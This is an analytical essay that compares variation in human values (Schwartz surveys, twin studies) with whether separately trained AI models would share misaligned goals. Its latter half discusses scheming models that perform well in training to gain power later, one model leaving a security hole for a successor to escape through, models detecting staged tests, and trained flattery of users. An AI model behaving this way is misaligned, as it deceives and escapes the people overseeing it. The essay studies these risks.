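The psychologist Shalom Schwartz derived ten types of value from three things that every society has to manage: people's biological needs, their dealings with one another, and the survival of the group. *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (Schwartz, 1994) assessed the theory with 97 samples from 44 countries.

The theory arranges the ten values in a circle. Neighboring values are easy to pursue together, and opposite ones conflict. Tradition, conformity and security lie across from stimulation and self-direction, while power and achievement lie across from benevolence and universalism. To test this, researchers find which values' ratings rise and fall together within a country, and plot the values so that closely related ones sit near each other. Roughly the same circle appears in almost every country. For example, a person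 who rates tradition very high will usually rate stimulation lower. Schwartz (2022) concludes that people everywhere experience these conflicts.

People also tend to rank the ten values in a similar order. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, compared general samples of adults from 13 countries with about 14,000 schoolteachers from 56 countries and about 19,000 students from 54. Each person rated specific values, such as honesty or wealth, from −1 ("opposed to my principles") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). The average ranks were:

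| Value | What it aims at | Adults | Teachers | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to you | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | 2= | 2 | 2 |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | 2= | 3 | 3 |
| Security | Safety and stability | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Conformity | Obedience, politeness and self-restraint | 5 | 5 | 6 |
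| Achievement | Success by society's standards | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Stimulation | Excitement and novelty | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Tradition | Respect for inherited customs | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Power | Wealth, authority and control over others | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Schwartz and Bardi then correlated each country's ten averages with those of the other countries. The mean correlation was 0.92 for the general samples, 0.90 for teachers and 0.91 for students. African countries matched the rest less well, at 0.80 for teachers and 0.73 for students. In all the black African samples, people put conformity first and gave self-direction unusually low ratings. Schwartz and Bardi suspected that the odd task of rating abstract words on a numerical scale produced unreliable answers in a few of these samples. But the African samples agreed closely with one another, so the difference is probably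 real.

Countries can have the same average values even when many individuals within them differ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people in every country rate benevolence one point above stimulation on average, and that this gap has a standard deviation of 1.5 points between individuals. About a quarter of people would still rate stimulation higher.

It is also strange that power comes last everywhere, given how hard people work for status. This is partly because Schwartz's "achievement" includes social approval, so it covers some of what anthropologists call prestige. People may also be reluctant to describe wealth and authority as guiding principles. Schwartz and Bardi reply that people's ratings predict behavior such as voting and career choice, and that people who like to make a good impression don't give systematically different ratings. This is good evidence that the differences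 between people are real, but weaker evidence that the average is accurate, because if everyone understated their interest in power by one point, the ratings would predict behavior just as well.

### Seven rules in sixty societies

Surveys reach only people who can fill in a questionnaire, so *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) used anthropologists' written descriptions to cover a wider range of societies. It tested the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behavior: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favors and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly, and respecting other people's property.

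Property is perhaps the least obviously cooperative of these, but the earlier game of hawks and doves shows how it works. Two hawks that fight over food average −3 each. If both instead follow the rule "fight if you got there first, otherwise retreat", and each arrives first half the time, they average 2 and nobody gets hurt. A hawk among rule followers would average only 0.5, because half the time it would meet an owner willing to fight.

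Curry and colleagues searched an archive of ethnographies for passages about ethics and norms in 60 societies, which the archive's creators had chosen to represent the world's main regions. They found 3,460 relevant paragraphs from 603 sources. Two of the researchers read them all, and a third reader who didn't know the hypothesis checked the 1,426 that seemed to bear on the seven behaviors. The paragraphs contained 962 moral judgments of these behaviors, and 961 were favorable. The exception was a report by one ethnographer that the Chuuk of Micronesia admired open theft because it showed that the thief wasn't intimidated. Seven other passages about the Chuuk supported respect for property.

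The evidence is weaker than 961 out of 962 suggests. On average, the passages covered only 4.4 of the seven behaviors per society, so there was no evidence for more than a third of the possible combinations. The readers agreed on 87% of their initial decisions, but most of those decisions were that a passage didn't mention a given behavior. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.58 overall and 0.14 for fairness. They resolved their disagreements by discussion. The test was also fairly easy to pass. Merely mentioning "property rights" counted as approval, and the rule against theft only had to protect members of one's own group, so a society that admired raiding its neighbors could still pass.

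People who agreed on all seven rules could still disagree about which to follow when two conflict. Curry and colleagues found 18 other passages in which the rules conflicted, and in half of them helping one's family conflicted with helping one's group. For example, two people who approve of both may disagree about whether to report a brother to the police.

### Within and between countries

Variance lets us compare differences between countries with differences within them. Suppose three people in one country rate tradition 2, 4 and 6, and three in another rate it 3, 5 and 7. The country averages are 4 and 5, and the overall average is 4.5. Each country's average is 0.5 from the overall average, so the variance between countries is 0.5², or 0.25. Within each country, ratings differ from the country's average by −2, 0 and 2, so the variance is (4 + 0 + 4)/3, or about 2.67. The total variance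 is about 2.92, and the between-country share is 0.25/2.92, or about 9%. Knowing someone's country therefore helps a little in guessing their rating. If you picked one person at random from each country, the person from the second country would give the higher rating two times out of three.

Real surveys give similar figures. In *Cross-cultural differences in a global "survey of world views"*, Saucier, Kenner and colleagues (2015) analyzed answers from students in 30 countries. Differences between countries accounted for about 8% of the variance in ratings of Schwartz's ten values and about 7% of the variance in personality. They noted that this agreed with earlier estimates in *Whence differences in value priorities?* (Fischer and Schwartz, 2011), which used three collections of surveys with about 169,000 respondents in total. Fischer and Schwartz found more consensus than disagreement between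 countries. Only conformity values looked like good candidates for values that members of one culture share and other cultures don't.

Religion varies much more from place to place. In the student survey, country accounted for 34% of the variance in answers to questions about religious practice and experience, and 39% for how often people attended a church, mosque or temple. Country also accounted for a large share of the variance on some questions about customs, such as 30% for whether mothers sleep beside children over two. But those questions asked students to describe their society rather than themselves, so one would expect students from the same country to give similar answers.

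Another large study, *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018), used choices as well as ratings to survey 80,000 people in 76 countries that hold about 90% of the world's population. To measure patience, interviewers asked people to choose between money today and a larger sum in a year, then changed the larger sum according to each answer. After five choices, they knew roughly how much extra money would persuade that person to wait. The questions on altruism included how much of an unexpected 1,000 euros, or the local equivalent, someone would give away. Falk and colleagues picked the questions because the answers predicted what people did in experiments with real money.

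Country accounted for 13.5% of the variance in patience, 12.3% in altruism, 12.0% in returning favors, 9.0% in risk taking, 8.2% in trust and 7.0% in taking revenge or punishing unfairness. Falk and colleagues acknowledge that these shares are too low, because people's answers vary a little from day to day. This noise inflates the variance within countries but mostly cancels out in a country's average, which is taken over a thousand people. If only a third of the measured variance reflected stable differences, the true shares would be three times as large, or about 40% for patience. But repeated tests usually correlate at 0.5 to 0.6, which implies less noise and would put the share for patience at about a quarter. In either case, most of the variation would be between people in the same country.

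Sex accounts for less than 1% of the variation in willingness to take risks, even though women were less willing than men in 95% of the countries. The average gap was about 0.17 standard deviations. If half the population are women, each sex averages 0.085 standard deviations from the overall mean, and the square of that, about 0.007, is the share of the variance that sex accounts for.

### What twins can reveal

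Since most of the variation in values lies within countries, national culture can't explain much of it. Psychologists have studied twins to look for other sources. As in the studies of sweet taste, they compare identical twins with fraternal twins, who are about half as similar genetically.

The standard method divides the variance in a trait into three parts that add up to 1. The genetic part, *A*, is the heritability. The shared environment, *C*, covers everything apart from genes that makes children raised together alike, such as their parents' church or the neighborhood. The unshared environment, *U*, covers whatever makes them differ, such as separate friends or an illness, and also includes errors of measurement. If the correlation is *r*ᵢ for identical twins and *r*f for fraternal twins, then

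*r*ᵢ = *A* + *C*

*r*f = *A*/2 + *C*

Subtracting the second equation from the first and doubling gives *A* = 2(*r*ᵢ − *r*f). It follows that *C* = 2*r*f − *r*ᵢ and *U* = 1 − *r*ᵢ. If identical twins' ratings of tradition correlate at 0.45 and fraternal twins' at 0.25, the heritability is 0.40, and the shared environment accounts for 0.05 of the variance and the unshared environment for 0.55.

*Beyond culture and the family* (Twito and Knafo-Noam, 2020) reviewed all the published twin studies of values. In most studies, and for most values, identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins. Heritability estimates ranged from 24.5% to 85.7%, excluding those too close to zero to be statistically significant. The shared environment generally mattered less, and the unshared environment contributed to every value.

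People's values already differ in childhood. In *Values in Middle Childhood*, Uzefovsky, Döring and Knafo-Noam studied 174 pairs of seven-year-old Israeli twins. Genes accounted for between 29% and 47% of the variance in three of the four broad groups of values. They found no genetic contribution to the fourth, openness to change, but the shared environment accounted for 19% of its variance. These percentages are rough because the sample was small.

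The heritability of values is fairly typical of human traits. In 2015, Tinca Polderman and colleagues combined fifty years of twin research on nearly 18,000 traits and found an average heritability of 49%, with the shared environment explaining another 17% of the variation. Most of those traits were things like blood pressure, intelligence or psychiatric symptoms, so the average is only a rough guide to values. The shared environment usually has modest effects in adults, according to *Physical and Cultural Inheritance Enhance Agency*, though attitudes may be an exception.

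### Objections to the twin method

The method assumes that identical twins' surroundings are no more alike than fraternal twins' in ways that affect the trait. But identical twins often spend more time together and may copy each other's opinions. If copying had added 0.05 to their correlation in the example above, the correlation without copying would be 0.40. The heritability would then be 0.30 rather than 0.40, because the formula doubles any error in the correlation.

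Another problem has the opposite effect. People tend to marry someone with similar politics and religion, so fraternal twins may share more than half of the genes that affect those attitudes. If they shared 60%, the same correlations of 0.45 and 0.25 would imply a heritability of 0.50 and no effect of the shared environment. *Missing compared to what?* describes an analysis of conservatism among Australian twins that tried to correct for this by including data on the attitudes of married couples.

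If children take their values partly from each parent, culture may also make relatives resemble one another in the same pattern that genes would. *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* explains that in one such case, researchers can't separate cultural from genetic effects without data on families split up by adoption or fostering. Comparing identical and fraternal twins helps, but only if parents teach both kinds equally.

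Emily Willoughby and colleagues (2021) addressed this problem by studying 394 adoptive and biological families whose children were over 30. Adopted children don't share their parents' genes, so any resemblance in attitudes must come from something else, such as upbringing. Both genes and parents influenced most of the seven political attitudes in the study. Genes had the largest effects on religiousness and social liberalism, while parents had the largest effects on general political orientation and egalitarianism. Parents therefore seem to have a lasting effect on political views that some twin studies may have missed.

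Researchers can also look at DNA directly. Comparing siblings is especially useful, because chance determines which of a parent's two copies of a gene each child receives. In 2022, Laurence Howe and colleagues compared about 178,000 siblings and found that genetic variants appeared to have smaller effects on traits such as education and smoking within families than in the general population. Family background or the choice of partners had therefore inflated the usual estimates. The study didn't cover values, but genetic studies of values surely call for the same caution.

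These objections make any precise percentage doubtful, but they don't make it likely that genes have no influence on values. As with sweetness, even a correct percentage would describe only the differences between people.

### Different weights or different motives

People who want the same things can still make opposite choices. Suppose two people are comparing two jobs, and both care about security and excitement. A post office job scores 8 for security and 2 for excitement, and a job on a fishing boat scores 3 and 9. If *m*ₖ(*x*) is how well option *x* satisfies motive *k*, and *w*ᵢₖ is the weight that person *i* gives that motive, then the value of the option to that person is

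*V*ᵢ(*x*) = Σ *w*ᵢₖ *m*ₖ(*x*)

Someone who gives security a weight of 0.7 and excitement 0.3 values the post office at 6.2 and the boat at 4.8. Someone with the weights reversed values them at 3.8 and 7.2. These two people have the same motives but weight them differently. A person with different motives would care about something to which others give no weight, or would lack a motive that nearly everyone else has.

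Schwartz's circle suggests that much of the variation in people's values is in how much weight they give to the same motives. If many people had quite different sets of motives, their ratings probably wouldn't form the same pattern in so many countries. Schwartz and Bardi also report a direct attempt to find motives that the questionnaire had missed. Researchers in 18 countries added as many as six values that seemed important in their own culture, and the new values fitted into the existing ten types. That doesn't rule out a motive that only a few people have, because people can rate only the values on the list.

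Genetic evidence gives the idea of different weights a little more support. Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues (2016), in *The genetics of neuroticism and human values*, used a score that adds up many genetic variants associated with neuroticism, a tendency to worry and feel distress. They correlated it with values around the whole circle. If a tendency shifts the balance between common motives, its correlation with a value at angle θ should follow a wave:

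*r*(θ) = *a* cos(θ − φ)

Here φ is the point on the circle where the correlation is highest, and *a* is the size of the correlation at that point. The correlation should fall for values farther from φ and turn negative on the opposite side of the circle. Zacharopoulos and colleagues found a wave of this kind, so someone with a high score probably has the usual motives in a somewhat different balance.

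People sometimes give a motive so little weight that it is effectively missing. Anthony Bogaert found in 2004 that about 1% of a large British sample said they had never felt sexually attracted to anyone. Sexual attraction must have been about as important to human reproduction as any other motive, so a drive can be missing in some people even if it helped their ancestors reproduce.

People also differ in what they have learned to attach their motives to. A devout Hindu and a devout Catholic may give tradition the same rating in a survey of abstract values, though they pray to different gods and would raise their children differently. The variety in what people pursue, such as racing pigeons or worshipping a particular god, probably comes mostly from these learned attachments and from differences in how much weight people give each motive. Motives that only a few people have, or that a few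 people lack, seem to contribute much less, though researchers have no way to quantify these contributions.

### Why surveys can't give the shared fraction

The variance from these surveys isn't enough to calculate the shared fraction *S*. As with the sugar in a drink, the calculation also requires knowing what would be best for fitness, which the surveys don't measure. Falk and colleagues set the world average of every preference to zero, which makes results easier to compare but leaves only the differences between people. Using the original answers wouldn't solve the problem, because a person who rates benevolence 5 may care about others too much for their own fitness, too little, or about the right amount.

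Patience is one of the few traits for which anyone has tried to calculate the level that maximizes fitness. The anthropologist Alan Rogers argued in 1994 that natural selection should make people discount the future by about 2% a year, partly because a benefit to a child counts half as much for a parent's genes as a benefit to the parent. Other theorists disputed his derivation. Even if he was right, preferring 100 euros now to 107.50 in a year doesn't necessarily reduce someone's fitness, since they may need the money for rent or doubt that the later payment will arrive.

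The result would also depend on which questions researchers chose. They usually want to explain differences, so they have little reason to include a question that everyone answers the same way. In Schwartz's survey, people rate how much they value an exciting life, but not how much they want to keep breathing. People would look far more alike in a survey with fifty questions about breathing, drinking water and avoiding fire.

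## The inference from humans to AI: what corresponds to a species and what to a person

Humans are one species whose members share basic drives but differ in how strongly they feel them and in what they attach them to. AI models may not show the same mixture, because a trained model could correspond to a whole species, to one person, or to one lineage among many, and the human evidence implies something different in each case.

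### Would the next model want the same thing?

In his 2020 post on homogeneity, Evan Hubinger predicted that the advanced AI models in use at any one time would be much alike and about equally well aligned. His reasons were largely economic. Training a model costs far more than running it, so most organizations would use or adapt an existing one. A rival that trained its own would copy a method that had already worked, because a failed training run is expensive.

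Two models can be equally misaligned and still want different things, such as paperclips and staples. When a commenter asked why misaligned goals should be similar, Hubinger gave four reasons:

- Copies of one model have the same goals.
- A misaligned model that helps to build its successor may steer the successor toward its own goals.
- Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data, mostly preserves the goals it already has.
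- Developers who start again from scratch with much the same training process will usually get similar proxies, because training favors those that are simple or quick to compute.

Copying, fine-tuning and influence over successors all pass a goal from one model to another. Only the preference for simple proxies would give two unconnected models the same goal.

The commenter expected developers to fine-tune with similar algorithms but very different data, and thought that alignment would depend heavily on this fine-tuning. Hubinger replied that a sufficiently general model can already do most tasks, so fine-tuning only has to direct it to the right task and is unlikely to change its goals.

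*Wouldn't weak AI agents provide warning?*, a question posted on LessWrong, takes the opposite view. It suggests that developers could make successive models very unlikely to share goals just by making "modest changes to model structure and seed each time", because the values that emerge from training should be "fairly chaotic". The writer offers this as an intuition and asks whether it is wrong. A chaotic process can still end in the same place each time. A tiny change in how you release a double pendulum soon leads to a completely different motion, but friction eventually brings it to rest hanging straight down.

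The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes an intermediate position in *Scheming AIs* (2023). He considers whether advanced models might perform well in training to gain power later, and puts the probability at about 25% for a somewhat better than human model trained by ordinary methods to pursue goals. In the usual version of this story, the model behaves well so that training won't alter its goals. It has less need to protect them if its successors will have the same goals anyway. In Carlsmith's example, a future GPT-6 that cared about some data structure could leave a security hole for GPT-8 to escape through, if it was confident that GPT-8 would care about the same structure. The possibility that different models have similar goals by default is one of the two alternatives to the usual story that worry him most.

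Carlsmith expects GPT-6's values to be much closer to those of GPT-8, or of a similar model from another company, than to any given human's. But he adds that differences in training may strongly shape models' motives, so models might differ from one another even more than people do.

The comparison with humans is fairly easy to satisfy. Suppose two separately trained models miss their developers' target by *b* + *e*₁ and *b* + *e*₂, where *b* is the common error and the *e*ᵢ are independent. The average squared distance between the models is 2Var(*e*), and their average squared distance from the target is *b*² + Var(*e*). So they are closer to each other than to the target when Var(*e*) is less than *b*², or equivalently when the shared fraction *S* is above one half. With the earlier values of 3 for *b* and 4 for Var(*e*), the average squared distances are 8 and 13. A particular human would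 usually differ from the target too, which makes the comparison easier still to satisfy. So Carlsmith could be right about this even if GPT-6 and GPT-8 disagreed about a good deal.

### One trained model as the species

Suppose a species corresponds to one trained model, and its members to that model's copies and fine-tuned versions. These versions would share whatever drives they got from the original, just as people share a liking for sweetness inherited from common ancestors. A version that gives medical advice and another that writes code might both seek approval, one from patients and the other from programmers, much as people share drives but direct them at different things.

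Exact copies of a trained network would have more in common than any two people. Even identical twins must separately learn to talk, make friends and decide what to believe. A copied network starts with everything the original had learned, so the copies can differ only because of what happens afterward.

This comparison supports Hubinger's points about copying and fine-tuning. It gives little reason to expect a second model, trained from new starting weights, to have the same drives. To see why, split the error into three parts. If individual *i* belongs to family *j*, its miss is

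*d*ᵢⱼ = *b* + *f*ⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼ

Here *b* is the error that the process produces every time, *f*ⱼ is an error common to one family, and *e*ᵢⱼ is an error specific to one individual. Both *f*ⱼ and *e*ᵢⱼ average zero. For models with separate origins, the shared fraction is *b*²/(*b*² + Var(*f*) + Var(*e*)).

Anyone who studies a single species can measure only the sum *b* + *f*ⱼ. If people miss the target by 3 on average, evolution might produce that error every time (*b* = 3), or the error might be an accident of human ancestry (*b* = 0 and *f*ⱼ = 3). Surveying more people wouldn't distinguish these cases. If Var(*e*) is 4, the shared fraction for separate families would be 0.69 when *b* = 3 and no family has an error of its own, but zero when *b* = 0.

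One of the main explanations for human similarity also fails to carry over to separate training runs. Sexual reproduction tends to break up rival designs for complex machinery, but two networks trained separately never have to combine their weights, so their inner workings are free to differ completely. (Developers do sometimes average the weights of several models, but this generally works well only if the models started from the same one.)

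### One life as a training run

A person's genes build a brain that can learn, along with some innate rewards such as the pleasure of sweetness. They don't specify what that person will value at 40, because those values also depend heavily on experience. So the genome might correspond to the program a developer writes, including the network's architecture and the reward function. A brain's connections would correspond to the weights, and each human life to one training run.

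The AI researcher Quintin Pope has estimated that if a brain makes two small adjustments per second as it learns, it makes more than a billion in 20 years, while selection shifts the gene pool once. The estimate is very rough, but even at a much lower rate, most of the detail in an adult's mind would come from learning.

On this view, models trained with shared rewards should develop shared drives, and different training data should attach those drives to different things. The surveys and field studies suggest roughly the same pattern in people.

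Identical twins are the closest human equivalent to running the same program twice. In the British sample, their liking for strong sugar water correlated at 0.50. If σ² is the variance across all the twins, the average squared difference between identical twins is 2(1 − 0.50)σ², or σ², compared with 2σ² for two unrelated people, so the typical gap between identical twins is about 71% of the gap between strangers. Some of the gap between identical twins comes from measurement error, but the same genes evidently don't produce the same strength of liking each time.

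Two training runs that differ only in their seed should be more alike than twins in one respect, because both networks see the same data, while even twins have different experiences. This counts against the idea that a new seed alone would give models very different goals. Their goals could still differ greatly when developers also change the data, as they usually do between one model and the next.

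The comparison with human evolution fits reinforcement learning better than it fits pretraining on text written by many people with different values. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith points out that a model has to understand words like "helpfulness" and "honesty" early on to predict such text well. Humans, by contrast, had no concept of genetic fitness until long after their drives had evolved. A model can understand honesty without caring about it, but Carlsmith thinks that having the concept so early makes it more likely to shape the model's motives.

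Pretraining may also make separate models more alike by giving them a shared set of concepts that people don't have at birth. If two developers pretrain on much the same text, both models will probably learn the concepts of helping a user, flattering a user and appearing honest. Rewards in later training can then strengthen a motive built from any of these concepts, good or bad.

### Separate developers as separate lineages

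All humans have roughly the same innate rewards, but each AI developer chooses the rewards used to train its models. One company might reward a model mainly for passing automated tests of its code, and another mainly for giving answers that users like. In that respect, the two companies' models resemble separate lineages living on different diets, so the relevant evidence is convergent evolution, in which unrelated lineages evolve similar traits.

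Cats, which eat meat, lost the ability to taste sweetness, and hummingbirds, which drink nectar, regained it. This suggests that a shared pressure matters more than common ancestry. By analogy, models from two different companies would share a proxy goal if both companies' training rewarded it, and a model would often lack that goal if its own training did not.

Flattery is a plausible example of a wrong goal that separately trained models would share. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* notes that training often reinforced language models for flattering users, and suggests that they now have something like a basic impulse to do it, which can be dangerous when a user is close to psychosis. Any company that rewards answers according to whether users like them creates the same pressure. But models that all flatter users may still differ in how they do it. Hummingbirds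 and people both like sugar, but hummingbirds spit out sucralose. Similarly, two models might both seek approval, but one might praise a bad business plan while the other only avoids mentioning its flaws.

Companies are also less independent than lineages. They collect much of the same text, read the same research and copy methods that work. Similar behavior in ten AI products could be weak evidence of convergence if all ten were adapted from three models. The same problem arose with the carnivores, many of which had inherited the same loss of the sweet receptor.

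A common starting point can make separate attempts come out alike, as when hummingbirds and songbirds both adapted the savory receptor to taste sugar, although people sometimes cite this kind of dependence on history as a reason to expect varied results. Carlsmith distinguishes several questions that the term "path dependence" combines: whether a training run would turn out differently with new starting weights, whether a slight change to the procedure would alter the result, and whether it matters that training has to build a network in small steps rather than jump straight to a finished one.

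Having to proceed in small steps could affect the outcome even if new starting weights made no difference. Carlsmith mentions that evolution has apparently had trouble producing wheels, perhaps because the intermediate stages wouldn't be useful. Wheels also might not be much use in most natural surroundings. The obstacle of useless intermediate stages depends on the path, but every lineage of animals faces it, so it makes them more alike.

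Some experiments by Chris Mingard and collaborators suggest that the path may matter less than one would think. As Carlsmith describes their results, gradient descent in some settings acts roughly as though it drew random starting weights again and again until it found a network that already performed well. Let *P*(*g*) be the probability that random weights happen to produce behavior *g*. Among the behaviors that fit the training data, a run would then end with *g* with probability

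*p*(*g*) = *P*(*g*) / Σ *P*(*h*)

where the sum covers every behavior *h* that fits. The probability that two independent runs agree is the sum of the squares, Σ *p*(*g*)².

Suppose only two behaviors fit the data, as in CoinRun, where an agent could fetch the coin or run to the right. If random weights produced the simpler one nine times as often as the other, 90% of runs would end with it, and two runs would agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82. If ten behaviors fitted equally well and were equally common, two runs would agree only a tenth of the time. A preference for simplicity therefore wouldn't be enough to make runs agree if many wrong goals were equally simple. Hubinger's point about simple proxies holds only if one proxy, or a few very similar ones, is much easier to reach than the alternatives.

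Carlsmith considers these results weak evidence and guesses that the path does matter. The results also concern networks in general rather than models with complicated goals.

### Whether evolution is a good comparison at all

Some critics think AI researchers should stop comparing training with evolution. One of Pope's objections is to the familiar claim that evolution trained humans in the ancestral environment and then deployed them in the modern one, because no individual lived in both. A modern adult's brain developed in a world with contraception and supermarkets, so ancient and modern people are better thought of as separate training runs of a similar program on different data. On that view, we can learn little from their differences about how a single trained model would behave in a new situation.

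Pope's correction supports comparing a person's life to a training run, but the comparison applies better to learned values than to innate rewards such as sweetness. People who enjoy sucralose are responding to an old reward under new conditions, much as a network might if its developer kept the reward function and changed the data.

In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope also responds to the argument that selection for fitness left people with a desire for ice cream. He argues that selection couldn't act against a taste for ice cream because there was none in the ancestral environment, whereas developers can penalize a model for behavior they don't want.

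If developers can see an error, they can correct it in the next model, and errors common to every run should be among the easiest to find. Suppose correction reduces *b* from 3 to 1 and leaves Var(*e*) at 4. The average squared miss would fall from 13 to 5, making the models better, and the shared fraction would fall from 0.69 to 0.2, making their remaining errors less alike.

Whether separately trained models keep the same error depends on whether developers notice it. A defender of Yudkowsky and Soares gave the example of tigers, which are bright orange. Deer and many other prey can't easily tell orange from green, so their eyesight put no selection pressure on tigers to become less orange. Developers may have blind spots too. If companies use similar tests, they will probably miss some of the same errors, which would then remain in all their models.

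Pope was arguing more broadly against the "sharp left turn", the idea that AI models' abilities might suddenly leap ahead while their alignment failed to keep up, as human abilities leapt ahead of natural selection. According to *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, he attributes the human leap to culture, which let people pass on part of what they had learned instead of losing all of it when they died. Pope holds that this explains the leap completely, and that AI development has no such bottleneck to remove.

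Someone who found the comparison more useful replied that AI training has its own version of culture. A new model usually starts from random weights, but it is trained on much of the same text as the last one, and the older model may also grade its answers. An error could then spread between models that share no weights, just as unrelated people can pick up the same superstition. Hubinger described a model influencing its successors, and this is another way that could happen, even if the older model doesn't intend it.

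A critic on LessWrong argued in 2026 that the comparison fails because evolution produces a phenotype, a general type of organism with certain traits, while training produces an individual mind. To make everyone pursue genetic fitness, evolution would have needed a genome that reliably gave adults that abstract goal, whatever happened to them as children, and such a genome may be impossible. A developer would face the same difficulty if she could choose a network's architecture and learning rate but not its training data. But she can adjust every weight in response to the network's behavior, so evolution's failure is very weak evidence that she will fail.

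This seems right, and it seriously weakens the human case as evidence that trained goals will be wrong. It matters less for the narrower question of whether wrong goals would be shared, because developers also reuse architectures and rewards from one run to the next. The critic accepts that a process can select for one thing and produce a mind with different goals, but he objects to using evolution to support anything stronger. He compares that to estimating the deaths in a coming war from the average of all past wars when you already know which countries would be fighting. Experiments on trained networks are now available and should count for much more than the history of any animal.

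### Breeders instead of natural selection

The selective-breeding reply to Yudkowsky and Soares offers dog breeding as a better comparison for AI training than human evolution. Breeders choose which traits to favor and the animals' surroundings, much as developers choose rewards and data. The results are fairly reassuring. Dogs have lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves, they respond strongly to human faces, and many breeds rarely attack people without provocation. Training also has advantages over breeding, since gradient descent can adjust every weight after each example, while breeders must wait generations for a useful mutation.

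Comparing AI training to breeding makes a departure from the developer's intentions seem less likely to be disastrous, but no less likely to be shared across models. Breeders wanted pugs and bulldogs with flat faces, and got dogs that struggle to breathe. Persian cats, also bred for flat faces, often have similar trouble. Nobody wanted this, but a shortened skull leaves less room for the airways, so the problem recurs whenever someone breeds for that shape. A side effect of a reward could likewise recur in every model if it followed closely enough from what developers rewarded.

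Defenders of Yudkowsky and Soares reply that breeders had an easier job. Breeders began with wolves, whose bodies and instincts limited how strange the results could be, whereas a network with random weights could turn into almost anything. They also never had to worry about what a dog would do if it could take control from people. Developers can try to stage such an opportunity for a model, but a capable model may detect that it is staged. These are good reasons to doubt that the results of dog breeding will carry over to very capable AI. The greater freedom of a network could also make separate training runs differ more than litters of puppies do, unless the data and the bias toward simplicity narrow the possibilities.

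### Unpredictable goals can still be shared

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a powerful AI's preferences to be complicated and very hard to predict from its training. Their online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses squirrels as an example. A squirrel hoards nuts because ancestors with a slight urge to hide food were more likely to survive the winter, and it probably doesn't know that winter is coming. The instinct is also imperfect. The few studies available suggest that squirrels lose more than 70% of the nuts they hide, apparently because they forget where they put them.

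Like the peacock's tail, this instinct would have been hard to predict, but squirrels share it. If training selects whichever mechanism most easily produces useful behavior, it may well select the same one in many runs. Carlsmith shares the worry that AI models' motives will prove alien to people, but every model could still have the same alien motive.

Some people argue that an AI's goals are unpredictable because many different goals would fit the training data. One defender of the book drew several odd shapes that all passed the same test, to illustrate how many different minds could do well in training. A critic objected that the number of shapes doesn't matter much if training strongly favors simple ones. The objection is sound, but the simplest goal may not be the intended one, in which case a strong preference for simplicity would make separate runs share the same wrong goal.

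Uncertainty about which goal training will produce is different from variation in the goal between runs. Suppose a forecaster can narrow a future model's goal to ten possibilities but has no idea which is most likely. Training might produce the same goal every time, or it might pick one of the ten at random on each run. In both cases, she gives each goal a 10% chance on the first run. After seeing the result, she can predict the next run's goal with certainty if training always produces the same one, but still has only a one in ten chance of being right if it picks at random.

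If she started with even odds on the two cases and two runs then ended with the same goal, she should become about 91% confident that the process always produces it, since 1/(1 + 0.1) is about 0.91. This holds only if the runs were independent. If both models were fine-tuned from one original that already had the goal, they would probably have matched in either case, and she would have learned almost nothing about the process.

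## Controlled experiments: training the same network many times

Two models with the same wrong goal are evidence about training in general only if their training runs were independent. A researcher can ensure this with a small network by training it many times with the same design, reward and procedure but a different random seed. She then gives every trained network the same choice. The error is systematic if nearly all of them choose wrongly in the same way, but if their choices vary, the differences are due to chance. Nobody can run this experiment on people, since even identical twins provide only two copies of a genome.

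An experiment with few runs will also probably miss rare quirks. If a quirk appears in one run in 500, 10 runs have a 98% chance of missing it (0.998¹⁰), and 100 runs still have an 82% chance.

### The yellow line and the yellow gem

In another maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, agents learned to reach a yellow line. When the researchers replaced it with a red line and a yellow gem, the agents generally went to the gem, so color seemed to guide their choice more than shape did. This happened with several seeds.

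In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested that explanation by training more than 1,000 agents. They first noticed that the original experiment's program shrank each picture before the agent saw it, which erased the line about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time. They redrew the objects in pure colors, used small mazes without dead ends, and cut one training run from 40 hours on a graphics processor to about 40 minutes. Each new seed changed the network's starting weights and the mazes it trained in, so "chance" here covers both.

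The researchers then tested every agent in the same 1,000 unfamiliar mazes. A trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object, while an agent moving at random took about 96, so they could tell from the step count whether an agent was still competent. They found that an agent heading for one object stepped on an invisible second object about 20% of the time. They therefore treated reaching an object first in 80% of mazes as a full preference for it.

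The first 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line in mazes with textured backgrounds. Most stayed competent and strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment, although several had no preference. But when the line was green instead of red, many agents chose it, while others still chose the gem.

The likely explanation is that the agents relied on different color channels. A digital image stores red, green and blue separately, and yellow is red plus green, so an agent could find the yellow line in the red channel, the green channel or both, and earn the same reward. An agent that relied on the red channel couldn't see a green line, so it would go to the yellow gem. One that relied on the green channel could see both objects, and might prefer the green line because it also had the right shape.

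The textures contained more of some colors than others, which made objects easier to see in some channels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected this was why red and green lines gave such different results. They trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, and the results for the two colors were much more alike. When these agents had to choose between a red line and a green line, they split roughly evenly. Many had no strong preference, presumably because they used both channels.

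If this explanation is right, an agent that prefers the green line to the red line should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line, because it can hardly see red. The first preference did predict the second, accounting for 56% of the variance (*R*² = 0.56). The rest must have other causes. One agent preferred the green line to the red line but the red line to the yellow gem, so it had probably learned something about shape.

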